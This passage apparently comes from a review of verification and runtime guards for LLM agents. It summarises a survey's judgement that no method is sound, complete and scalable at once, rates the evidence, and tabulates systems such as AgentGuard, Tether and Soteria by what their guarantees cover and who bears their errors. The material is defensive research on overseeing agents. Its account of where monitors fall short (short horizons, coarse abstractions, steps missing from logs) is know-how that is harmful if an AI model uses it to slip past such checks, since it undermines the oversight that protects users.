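In the verifier-tax study, the agent probably caused most of the shortfall in safe completions, and so many unsafe ones got through because the verifier used a coarse abstraction. There is little evidence against checking each call, as long as the check keeps enough information about earlier calls.

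### The survey's overall judgement

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended requirement and useful, and that each method falls short in a different way. In their account, static checks need a finite workflow specified in advance, and model checking of plans has handled 5 to 30 actions. Runtime monitors are the most mature option, but their guarantees cover single steps or short horizons. Language models that judge plans offer no guarantee of soundness.

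They also rate the evidence for nine main claims. Two get "moderate". The other seven, including the verifier tax, rest on one or two studies each and get the lowest rating, "very low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

These ratings concern measurements and don't weaken a theorem, although showing that a deployment meets a theorem's conditions also takes evidence. The survey's systematic search ended in May 2026, and a repeat search found ten earlier papers it had missed, including *AgentGuard*. Ray's later result qualifies the point about short horizons, because a gate with lasting memory can enforce a rule over a run of any length. The general judgement still holds, because such a gate may enforce a badly translated requirement or leave the task unfinished.

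The main systems make different claims, so their errors fall on different people:

| System | Concrete system the claim covers | What a counterexample means | Who bears the cost of imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentproof | The extracted workflow, with any model | A path through the graph, which may be spurious because the tool ignores branch conditions | Developers who judge each alarm |
| ProbGuard | One agent on tasks like the recorded ones | No single path, only a probability of staying safe below the threshold | Users whose runs it stops, and anyone harmed by a rare step it missed |
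| AgentGuard | One agent, as observed so far | A computed probability or cost that crosses a threshold | Staff who answer the alerts |
| TriCEGAR | The recorded runs | A path in the learned model, which counts as real only if the log supports it | Anyone harmed by a step missing from the log |
| AgentSpec | Any model, for the calls its rules cover | A requested call that meets a rule's condition | Rule writers, and users who answer its questions |
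| Tether | Any model whose commands run under its tracer | A command whose traced effects break the policy | Users whose harmless runs it stops |
| Soteria | Any model behind the gate, if the tool descriptions are right | A forbidden call, or a branch of the plan that breaks a policy | Policy writers, and users whose tasks stay unfinished |
| *LEANGUARD* | Any model behind the guard, if its evidence is accurate | A requested call and the rule it fails | Experts who review the rules, and users when the rules are crude |
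| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' gate | Any model behind the gate, if the risk estimates are right | A call whose worst-case risk reaches the threshold, even if its true risk is lower | Users with long runs, because small risks add up |
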